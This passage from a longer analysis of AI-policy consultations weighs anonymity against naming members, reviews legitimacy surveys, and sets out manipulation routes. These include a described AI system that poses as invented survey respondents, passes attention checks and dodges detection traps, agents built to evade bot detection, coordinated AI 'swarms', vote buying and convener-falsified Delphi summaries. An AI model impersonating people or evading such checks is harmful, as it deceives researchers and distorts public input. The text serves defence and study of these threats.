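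This example is invented. Chwalisz cites no cases of harassment or lobbying in setting out the OECD's privacy principle, and the Swiss organisers report none. This lack of reports is weak evidence that members aren't harassed or lobbied, because those who value their privacy may not want to publicise a complaint. For now, the case for protecting members of AI assemblies rests more on possible abuse than on documented abuse. Conveners could improve the evidence by publishing, without members' names, how many reported threats or approaches from interest groups.

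A company that wanted to stop a recommendation from a jury like Ireland's would need to persuade only five people. Keeping jurors' names private until the end makes such lobbying harder, and the public loses little if the convener publishes the evidence and votes.

But a company may be able to influence members without knowing who they are. According to Petit and Oleart, the organisers in Belgium gave members a list of books and films that included books by Microsoft's president and by the head of its AI business. Members may have benefited from reading these books, and the list also included dystopian fiction. Hiding members' names does not limit this kind of influence. The public can judge it only if the convener publishes everything it gives to members, including the reading list.

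## Surveys on what makes the public accept the result

Keeping members' names private may protect them from lobbying, but it could also make the public less willing to accept their advice. Surveys can measure whether people accept a process, but not whether they should accept it.

### Members who seem like oneself

In *It's Not Just the Taking Part that Counts*, Pow, van Dijk and Marien (2020) surveyed 1,018 people in Northern Ireland about a citizens' assembly on whether the region should stay in the United Kingdom. The assembly's 49 members had met for one day with no journalists present. After reading a short description with an infographic, respondents rated how similar the members were to them in general, in experience and in background. The members averaged 6.1 out of 10, compared with 2.5 for Northern Ireland's politicians.

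Each extra point of likeness was associated with about 0.57 points more willingness to accept the assembly's result, on a scale from 0 to 10, after adjusting for respondents' own views on staying in the United Kingdom. A brief description was evidently enough for people to form an impression of the members.

But this was not an experiment, and people who already like citizens' assemblies may assume that the members resemble them. Pow's *Mini-Publics and the Wider Public* reports a later survey experiment, also in Northern Ireland, that varied how an assembly selected its members and found no overall effect on perceived legitimacy. That makes it less likely that a convener could win much acceptance by advertising how ordinary an assembly's members are.

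People may also care more about sharing some traits with assembly members than others. Unionists and nationalists each put somewhat more importance than other respondents did on including their own side, but men and women showed no such difference about including their own gender. For an assembly on AI at work, the equivalent of political side might be whether members do jobs that AI could replace, and a convener could publish the number who do.

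### What people look for in a citizens' forum

Goldberg and Bächtiger (2022), in *Catching the ‘Deliberative Wave’?*, showed 2,039 Germans six pairs of imaginary citizens' forums and asked which forum in each pair they preferred. The researchers randomly varied nine features, including size, topic and recruitment, to estimate how much each affected the choice.

Respondents were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to choose a forum if its conclusion matched their own opinion. Only a large membership had as big an effect. They also preferred randomly selected members to volunteers, and a majority of about 71% to one of about 52%. Support was about 2.5 points lower for forums that could make binding decisions than for those that made recommendations to elected officials.

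Naming was not one of the nine features. The preference for a clear majority still matters for what conveners publish, because a large majority can reassure outsiders only if they hear about it. The Swiss assembly published no vote counts, so it could not reassure outsiders in this way.

### Advice that people dislike

In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the government should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week. They then described an imaginary decision that went against each person's answer, because people readily accept decisions they agree with.

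The researchers randomly varied how the decision came about. Some versions had no citizens' assembly. In others, an assembly had recommended the final decision, or had recommended the opposite and been overruled. Either parliament or voters in a referendum made the final decision. The table shows how each change affected ratings on scales from 0 to 10.

| Change to the process | Perceived fairness | Willingness to accept the decision |
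|---|---|---|
| Adding an assembly whose advice prevailed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Adding an assembly that was overruled | +0.45 | +0.14 (not statistically significant) |
| Holding a referendum instead of a vote in parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

Germann and colleagues conclude that an assembly's benefits largely depend on whether the authorities follow its advice. But the decision went against every respondent, so the assembly had always disagreed with the respondent when its advice was followed and agreed when it was overruled. People may have accepted the decision more readily because other citizens had studied the question and rejected their view, rather than because the authorities followed the assembly's advice.

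Ignoring an assembly's recommendations may do harm. *Mini-publics, (lack of) representativeness, and legitimacy beliefs* cites a 2023 study by van Dijk and Lefevere in which the gains in legitimacy reversed when the authorities did not carry out the recommendations. AI companies and governments run this risk when they hold assemblies without committing to a response.

The referendum raised acceptance about twice as much as an assembly whose advice prevailed. Referendum voters cast secret ballots, so people evidently don't need to know who supported a decision in order to accept it. But an AI panel, unlike a referendum, leaves out almost all citizens, so its convener may need to give them another reason to trust it.

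### Reasons, secrecy and the appearance of openness

A convener can explain a recommendation without revealing who argued for what. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011), in *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, gave people different accounts of how representatives had made decisions about schools. People accepted the process more readily if they learned the reasons for the decisions, even when the representatives had met behind closed doors and given those reasons only afterwards. Opening the whole discussion increased acceptance further only if the discussion was respectful and rational. A convener might therefore gain nothing by publishing the transcript of a bad-tempered expert panel.

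Negotiating in secret without explaining why can make the public less willing to accept the result. Juhl and Hilpert (2019), in *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, asked 2,575 Germans to rate an imaginary agreement between the European Union and Australia, on either trade or the environment. Some read that the public could see every proposal online immediately, some read that the public had no access until the negotiations ended, and some read nothing about the process. The agreement was the same in all three versions.

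People were about 20 percentage points less likely to rate either the environmental or the trade agreement positively when the process was secret than when it was fully open. Compared with no information about the process, secrecy lowered the share of positive ratings by about 20 points for the environmental agreement and about 9 for the trade agreement. Openness raised that share only for the trade agreement, perhaps because about three-quarters of people already liked the environmental one.

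The secret negotiators gave no reasons for what they had agreed, which may be why secrecy did more damage here than in the school experiment. They also hid their proposals, whereas a Delphi convener usually hides only who gave which answer. A Delphi study that publishes its questions, the spread of answers and the reasons behind them arguably resembles the open negotiations more than the secret ones. Some readers may still assume that an anonymous study is secret.

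People's beliefs about a process can matter more than how open it is. In an experiment with 1,099 participants, reported in de Fine Licht's *Transparency actually*, people who thought a decision process was transparent also thought it fairer and were more willing to accept the result. But they based that impression largely on cues, such as statements from outside sources, and the actual degree of transparency had no direct effect on acceptance.

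A list of members might therefore reassure people who never read it. It could also let a convener win undeserved acceptance for the process, for example by publicising the list while hiding one-sided briefing papers.

### When AI runs the discussion

Conveners increasingly use AI to moderate discussions and summarise what people say. In February 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) tested how 1,850 Germans felt about this. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as checking facts or summarising contributions. The survey randomly attributed three of the tasks to AI and three to people.

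Attributing a task to AI lowered respondents' willingness to take part by 0.30 points (about 15% of a standard deviation) and the quality they expected by 0.29 points (about 22%). They particularly disliked AI summarising and organising arguments, which many researchers consider its most promising use. They minded AI fact-checking no more than human fact-checking.

The effect depended on how concerned people were about AI's risks. According to the study's estimates, using AI lowers willingness to take part by about 0.47 points for someone whose concern is one standard deviation above average, and by 0.13 points for someone one standard deviation below. An AI-run consultation on AI rules might therefore put off the people who most want strict rules, and its results would then make the public look less concerned about AI than it is.

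Respondents were only imagining these discussions. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite a study by Tessler and colleagues in which people who had experienced AI facilitation were more satisfied with it than with human facilitation. But most people have to decide whether to join before they have tried it.

### Whom people want to decide AI rules

In polls, large majorities support independent oversight of AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported that 74% of American voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a spring 2024 survey in which majorities in all 11 countries favoured an independent authority for generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South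 Korea to more than 80% in Britain.

Few people object to something called "independent" or "bipartisan", so these answers don't show which body people would choose. Surveys that ask people to choose give less clear results. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an institution, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership.

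Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. People chose government regulation only about 3 percentage points more often than self-regulation by companies, and Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. Whether a proposal put safety ahead of innovation made a difference of 12 points, about four times as much as who would be in charge.

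The wording of questions about trust strongly affects the answers, so a company and its critics could accurately quote different figures. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 71% of Americans trusted independent experts on AI, 61% trusted technology companies and 51% trusted federal agencies. Yet *Lost in Translation* (2025) cites a 2024 poll in which people preferred AI developers as regulators, although only 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves.

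The surveys by Sargent and colleagues and by Lundgren and Tallberg didn't offer randomly chosen residents as an option, so they can't show how an assembly would compare with experts, officials or companies. Other evidence suggests that people want a say but are wary of handing over decisions. In Fathom's poll, 43% called community input in AI decisions "very important". In a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), only 8.4% wanted another person to make community decisions for them, and 3.7% wanted an AI to do it. An advisory assembly leaves the decision to somebody else, which fits the German preference for forums that only recommend.

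If people mainly value independence, publishing members' names has a clearer purpose for an expert panel than for an assembly, because outsiders can look up an expert's funding but would learn very little from the name of a randomly chosen assembly member.

### An experiment on names

None of these studies varied whether readers could see participants' names, so they give only indirect evidence on whether naming would increase acceptance. A convener could provide most of what seemed to help, including a profile of the members, vote totals and reasons, without naming anyone. But names might increase acceptance further, because they let outsiders check that the members exist and fit the published profile, and because readers may take advice more seriously if its authors are willing to publicly endorse it.

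A direct test could follow the Irish experiment. Researchers would ask people whether the government should license AI developers, then describe a panel that recommended the opposite of what each person wanted and a government that followed its advice. Everyone would read the same recommendation and the same reasons, with one of four levels of information about the panel:

- nothing about individual members
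- a profile of the group, including ages, occupations and financial ties to AI companies
- the same profile and a list of names
- the profile, the names, and each member's vote and reasons

Half the respondents would read about an expert panel and half about a citizens' assembly, making eight groups in all. The researchers should rotate several sets of invented names, because names can suggest gender and ethnicity.

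In the Irish experiment, adding an assembly raised acceptance by an average of 0.14 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 800 people per group, or 6,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Lundgren and Tallberg's sample was more than twice that size.

The researchers could also tell some respondents that every speaker to the panel worked for an AI company. If names raised acceptance just as much among these respondents, conveners should not treat acceptance as a sign that a process was fair.

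## How each format can be manipulated

Outsiders can make a fair process produce a false result by sending in fake participants or pressuring real ones. The convener can also bias the result deliberately. The table shows how vulnerable each format is to manipulation.

| Format | Fake participants | Pressure on real participants | Manipulation by the convener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study | Hard if the convener invites known experts, easier if people nominate themselves | Hard unless someone leaks the panel's names | False or selective summaries between rounds |
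| Polis conversation | Easy if anyone with the link can vote | Few voters are worth targeting, but published votes can help a buyer | Choice of statements |
| Citizens' assembly | Hard after a lottery | A few members can decide a close vote | Choice of speakers and briefing papers |
| Deliberative poll | Hard if the convener samples postal addresses, easier with an online panel | Private questionnaires hide each person's final answers | Choice of questions, speakers and briefing papers |
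| Expert panel | Hard, because outsiders can look up members' careers | Easy, because members' names are public | Choice of members |

### Fake participants

Someone who wanted to pose as 50 survey respondents once had to fill in 50 surveys or use crude software. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI system that answers surveys as an invented person. The system gave o4-mini, an OpenAI model, an age, income, level of education and other details, and recorded its answers to keep later ones consistent. It could also imitate a person's reading speed, mouse movements and typing mistakes, although Westwood left this slow stage out of the main tests.

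The system passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which survey companies use to catch bots and careless respondents. Researchers also try to expose AI by asking for things that hardly anyone can do, such as reciting the Constitution word for word. The system declined 97.7% of these requests. When Westwood added an instruction to favour the Republicans, the share of answers supporting their 2028 presidential candidate rose from 38% to 97%, but the invented people still reported a normal mix of party loyalties. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls late in the 2024 campaign, which had an average of 1,599 respondents. Each fake response would have cost about five cents.

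In *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026), five survey researchers objected that a fake participant can pass one survey much more easily than it can stay undetected on a managed panel, where companies check devices and track people's behaviour over many surveys. One of the five works for Prolific, which runs such a panel, and another used to advise it. Their objection is reasonable for commercial surveys, but most open consultations lack these defences, so a fake participant needs to get in only once.

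Estimates vary on how many survey respondents are already AI. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, that flagged as AI fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that outsiders could not verify these results because Prolific had not released its detection tool.

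In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested their methods for detecting AI agents on 211 people who took the survey in person. Their five best tests flagged 2.4% of these people, 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of those flagged online may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers. Mechanical Turk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than in-person respondents did, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers removed the flagged responses.

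Zhang and colleagues also asked independent experts to build AI agents that could escape detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the tests. They never caught a seventh, whose designer knew every test, but that agent cost $6.23 per survey and took almost three times as long as a person. The researchers think such agents are unlikely to be common, because people who fill in surveys for a $1 fee would lose money by using them. But someone who wants to change a policy doesn't need to profit from the fee, and 100 fake participants would cost $623, which is very little for a company facing an expensive safety rule.

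Fake participants can also work together. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes "swarms" of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions with little supervision. Older networks of fake accounts were recognizable because they posted similar messages at similar times. Swarms could look like many people who had independently reached the same view, which readers would take as strong evidence of public opinion. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from fake personas that people still direct. It says that the components of swarms exist, but that nobody has yet shown fully autonomous swarms to be in wide use. A small consultation is vulnerable even without autonomous swarms, because one person could easily direct 20 personas.

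### How few votes it takes

In the typical Polis conversation that Gelauff studied, each statement drew an average of about 79 votes. Suppose that 36 people agree with a statement, or 46%. If someone adds $k$ fake votes in favour, agreement reaches half when

$$\frac{36+k}{79+k}=\frac{1}{2}$$

which gives $k=7$. More generally, raising agreement to a threshold $t$ on a statement with $A$ agreements out of $N$ votes takes

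$$k=\frac{tN-A}{1-t}$$

fake votes, rounded up. Reaching 60% would take 29 and reaching 80% would take 136, so a high threshold makes it much harder to promote an unpopular statement. But it also makes a popular one easy to block. If 67 of the 79 voters agree, five fake votes against the statement bring agreement below 80%.

Coordinated voters can do more damage if Polis treats them as a separate opinion group, because it scores a statement by multiplying the levels of agreement in each group. Suppose there are two groups of 98 voters, and 89 in each agree with a statement, so that it scores 0.81. Eighteen fake participants then vote against it. If Polis puts them all in one of the existing groups, the score falls to 0.69, which is below the cut-off in Anthropic's exercise. If they vote alike on enough other statements to form a third group, the score falls to 0.04, although they make up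 only 8% of participants.

Fake participants who vote early can also bury an idea, because Polis's usual formula shows disliked statements less often. If a new statement's position on the opinion map doesn't change, five early disagreements reduce its weight in the random selection of statements to about 8% of its starting value, while five agreements would leave the weight almost unchanged.

Gelauff excluded two of 271 conversations because of concerns about the integrity of their votes. This doesn't show that manipulation is rare, since well-disguised fake votes would not have raised concern.

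Adding fake members to an assembly chosen by lottery is much harder. An impostor would have to receive an invitation, win a place and usually turn up in person for several days. *Public opinion trends in American society* similarly argues that AI is a greater threat to surveys if respondents can volunteer than if researchers identify them in advance.

A lottery also limits the influence of real people who organise. Suppose a lobby group has 1,000 committed supporters in a region of a million people. If they all join a Polis conversation that has attracted 332 other participants, they outnumber everyone else three to one. If the convener instead writes to 7,000 random residents, as the Swiss organisers did, about seven letters will reach supporters. Even if all seven volunteer, along with 177 other people, they can expect only one or two of the 40 seats.

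The protection is weaker if people can enter the lottery without an invitation. If 371 people apply for 24 places on a jury and a lobby group adds 100 applicants of its own, the group can expect to win about five places. That would be enough to block any recommendation under the Irish jury's rule.

Lobbying existing members is often more efficient than adding new ones, because a member who switches sides adds a vote to one side and removes one from the other. In a 40-member assembly split 22 to 18, persuading three members of the majority to switch would reverse the result, while doing so by adding members would take five.

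Checking identities does not stop real participants from coordinating. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026), which studies software for choosing arguments in deliberative polls, assumes that nobody votes twice but still tests attacks by groups of up to 25% of participants. In one attack, members link their own arguments to a popular one to benefit from its support. When AI writes the summary, a participant may be able to distort it without allies. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) examines how people can word their contributions to distort an AI-written consensus statement.

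### Real names on false comments

Asking for names doesn't keep out fake comments, because anyone can type someone else's name. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments, of which nearly 18 million were fake, according to the New York Attorney General's office (Fortune, 2021).

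Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) explains where most of the fake comments came from. A coalition of internet providers and trade groups paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, about 49 cents each. The campaign's contractors were supposed to attract real supporters with prizes such as gift cards, but they made up responses and attached real consumers' names without permission. The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. A 19-year-old student on the other side of the debate submitted 7.7 million comments under made-up names. Using real people's names arguably did more harm than inventing names, because it publicly attributed views to people who may have believed the opposite.

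In June 2025, Southern California's air pollution agency considered fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a consultant used an AI-powered platform called CiviClick to send the agency more than 20,000 comments against the plan. Agency staff asked a small number of the supposed senders whether they had written or authorised the comments. Only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the comments sent in their names. The board rejected the plan by seven votes to five.

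It isn't clear how the campaign used AI, or how many of the comments were false. Even if the five people who replied were typical, finding three false comments among them is consistent with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of all the comments being false. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue over any penalties on gas appliances. State lawmakers called for an official investigation in March 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

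A larger random check would have been much more informative. If staff had reached 100 randomly chosen commenters and all of them had confirmed their comments, the agency could have been 95% confident that fewer than 3% were false. A convener needs contact details for such a check but doesn't have to publish anyone's name.

Conveners can also make false comments less useful by disregarding how many comments they receive. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that US law does not require agencies to consider the number of comments, and focuses on the substance of the arguments. The totals may also be wrong. According to *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026), the official counter is easy to inflate, and news outlets reported 500,000 comments on a US grants rule when the true number was probably closer to the 50,000 or so that the government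 had posted.

### Pressure on real participants

To buy or coerce a vote, an outsider has to find the voter, make an offer or a threat, and check whether it worked. Publishing the list of members while a panel is still meeting makes them easy to find. Lobbyists can offer members paid work, employers can hint that a promotion is at risk, and a government can delay a research grant. If the convener also publishes each member's vote, these outsiders can see who complied.

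Real-name rules can make manipulation by bots harder but intimidation easier. Schroeder and colleagues note that such rules may deter bots but endanger dissidents, activists and whistleblowers. They also warn that swarms could use personalised abuse to drive academics and journalists out of public life.

A secret vote makes it hard to check whether a bought member complied. The buyer can promise to pay if the whole panel rejects a proposal, but then the bribe gives each member little reason to vote against it. Suppose a panel has 41 members, a lobbyist promises one of them $1,000 if the proposal fails, and each of the others is equally likely to vote either way. The member's vote decides the result only if the other 40 split evenly, which has a probability of

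$$\binom{40}{20}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{40}\approx 0.125$$

Voting as the lobbyist wants therefore raises the member's expected payment by only about $125. If each other member has a 60% chance of supporting the proposal, the increase is about $55.

Published totals can weaken the protection of a secret ballot. If a panel votes unanimously, everyone knows how each member voted. If a lobbyist pays five jurors to reject a proposal and only three votes go against it, the lobbyist knows that at least two of them broke the deal. A convener can avoid this by publishing a range, such as "more than 80% in favour", though outsiders would learn less about how far the panel agreed. A secret ballot also doesn't hide who attended, so a lobbyist could pay opponents to stay at home.

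Polis is vulnerable to vote buying because participants can reveal which row of the published data file is theirs. A buyer could tell each seller to answer ten unimportant statements in a particular pattern, then find that pattern in the file and check the seller's other votes. With three possible answers to each statement, there are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, patterns to choose from. Outsiders can use the same file to check the convener's work. A convener who expects vote buying could instead publish totals for each statement and let independent auditors examine the individual rows.

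An employer or relative can also watch someone vote online on a phone. Voting by keypad in a supervised room offers better protection, as long as nobody can photograph the keypad or the screen.

### The convener

A convener can influence people's answers before they are given, for example by putting misleading background figures in the questionnaire. Sackman asked whether Delphi directors set out baseline statistics so that all panellists start from the same facts. Shared figures make answers easier to compare, but if they are wrong, they could push everyone's estimates in the same direction. Experts who know the correct figures should be harder to mislead, but panellists often have to answer questions outside their specialty.

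Delphi studies also give the convener repeated chances to mislead panellists, who rely on its summaries to learn what the others think. Sackman complained that the method could produce "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Suppose panellists begin with an average estimate of $m_0$ and move a fraction $w$ of the way towards the figure in each summary. If the convener falsely reports $c$ every time, their average after $t$ revisions is

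$$m_t=c+(1-w)^t(m_0-c)$$

If experts initially put the chance of a serious AI accident at 20% on average, the convener falsely reports an average of 10% after each round, and the experts move 30% of the way toward that figure each time, their average falls to 17% after one revision and 14.9% after two. The experts really did give the final answers, so an auditor who checked only the last round would find nothing wrong. In a face-to-face meeting, members can count raised hands themselves.

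A convener can also mislead readers with accurate statistics. Sackman questioned the habit of reporting only the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers. If 76 experts put the chance of an accident at 5% and 24 put it at 95%, the interquartile range runs from 5% to 5%. A reader who saw only that range would think the whole panel agreed, when almost a quarter of its members thought an accident was very likely.

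Publishing the full spread of answers from every round would expose both tricks. Each panellist could also receive a private code to check that the published data contain their real answer. But like the rows in a Polis file, these codes would let panellists prove to an employer how they had answered. It would be safer to have an independent body, which should not depend on the convener for future work, compare the original answers with the summaries. This body needs access during the study, while there is still time to correct a false summary.

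Preregistration protects against choices that a convener makes after seeing the answers. The convener publishes a dated record of the questions, the rules for accepting statements and the planned analysis before anyone takes part. Without that record, a convener could compare two groups on ten unrelated questions and report only the most convenient difference. If the groups agree on everything and the convener uses the usual 5% test for each question, there is still a 40% chance of at least one apparent difference. Readers of a preregistered study would know about the other nine questions.

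Preregistration doesn't fix a question that was biased from the start. For an AI consultation, the convener could ask an AI company and a critic of the industry to review the wording beforehand, and publish any objections it rejects. The same review would help with the seed statements in Polis and the briefing papers in an assembly, where the convener influences participants mainly through the material it gives them.

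### Proving personhood without giving a name

The organizers of an open consultation need to stop one person from voting many times, but they don't usually need to know who anyone is. A personhood credential is digital proof that its holder is a real person, and the issuer gives each person only one. It can also prove that the holder is eligible, for instance as an adult resident of California.

An issuer, such as a government office, first checks that the applicant is a real person who does not already have a credential. The applicant's phone creates a secret number $s$, and the issuer signs a scrambled version of it without seeing the number itself. When the holder joins a consultation with the public label $c$, the phone computes a tag

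$$T=H(s,c)$$

where $H$ is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to carry out but practically impossible to reverse. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the convener that the tag comes from a properly signed secret without revealing the secret or the signature.

A person gets the same tag each time they try to join a consultation, so the convener can reject a second attempt. Another consultation uses a different $c$, which gives the person a different tag and prevents conveners from linking the two. In a well-designed system, even the issuer and the convener together can't work out whose tag it is from the credential alone. They might still identify someone from an internet address, a distinctive comment or a combination of personal details, since a district may have only one 34-year-old AI engineer.

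Within a consultation, the tag could serve as the lasting pseudonym that Moore recommends, and the convener could ban holders who broke the rules without learning their identities. Unlike the South Korean websites, the convener would hold no identity documents for hackers to steal, although the issuer might.

A credential can't prove that its holder is the one answering. Westwood points out that a person can pass a survey's identity check and then let AI complete the survey. People can also sell access. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell Mechanical Turk worker accounts. If people would lend a credential for $20, the seven votes in the Polis example would cost $140. Shifting a 1,000-person consultation from 50% to 55% support would take 112 extra votes, or $2,240.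 Credentials make manipulation more expensive, but a wealthy lobby group could still afford it.

Schroeder and colleagues suggest repeating the check from time to time, which would make a stolen account less useful. They also suggest small subscription fees to deter networks of bots. Repeated checks would take up honest participants' time and fees would take their money, and some would probably leave. Conveners would have to pay for the software and security checks, and issuers would have to pay staff to examine documents and help people who lose their phones. These costs are easier to justify for a credential that many services accept than for a single consultation.

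Some people could not get a credential. As Schroeder and colleagues note, millions of people online lack identification, and biometric checks, such as face or iris scans, carry privacy risks. People without smartphones would need another way to take part, and undocumented migrants may not want to approach a government office. Several issuers with different requirements could reach more people, but someone with credentials from three of them might be able to vote three times. To prevent this, the issuers would have to compare records, which would weaken the privacy that credentials are meant to provide.

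Excluding people can distort a result as much as fraud does. Suppose 1,000 real people would take part in a consultation, and 55% of them support a rule on the use of AI in welfare decisions. If 100 of them cannot get a credential, and 80 of those support the rule, a credential requirement reduces measured support to 52.2%. Adding 53 fake opponents to the original 1,000 participants would have the same effect.

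A convener that selects people by lottery can avoid most of these problems by mailing each person a single-use code. This includes people who have no passport or smartphone, and the convener can admit them without linking their names to their votes if it keeps no record of who received which code. The letter won't reach people without a fixed address, and anyone else in the household can open it.
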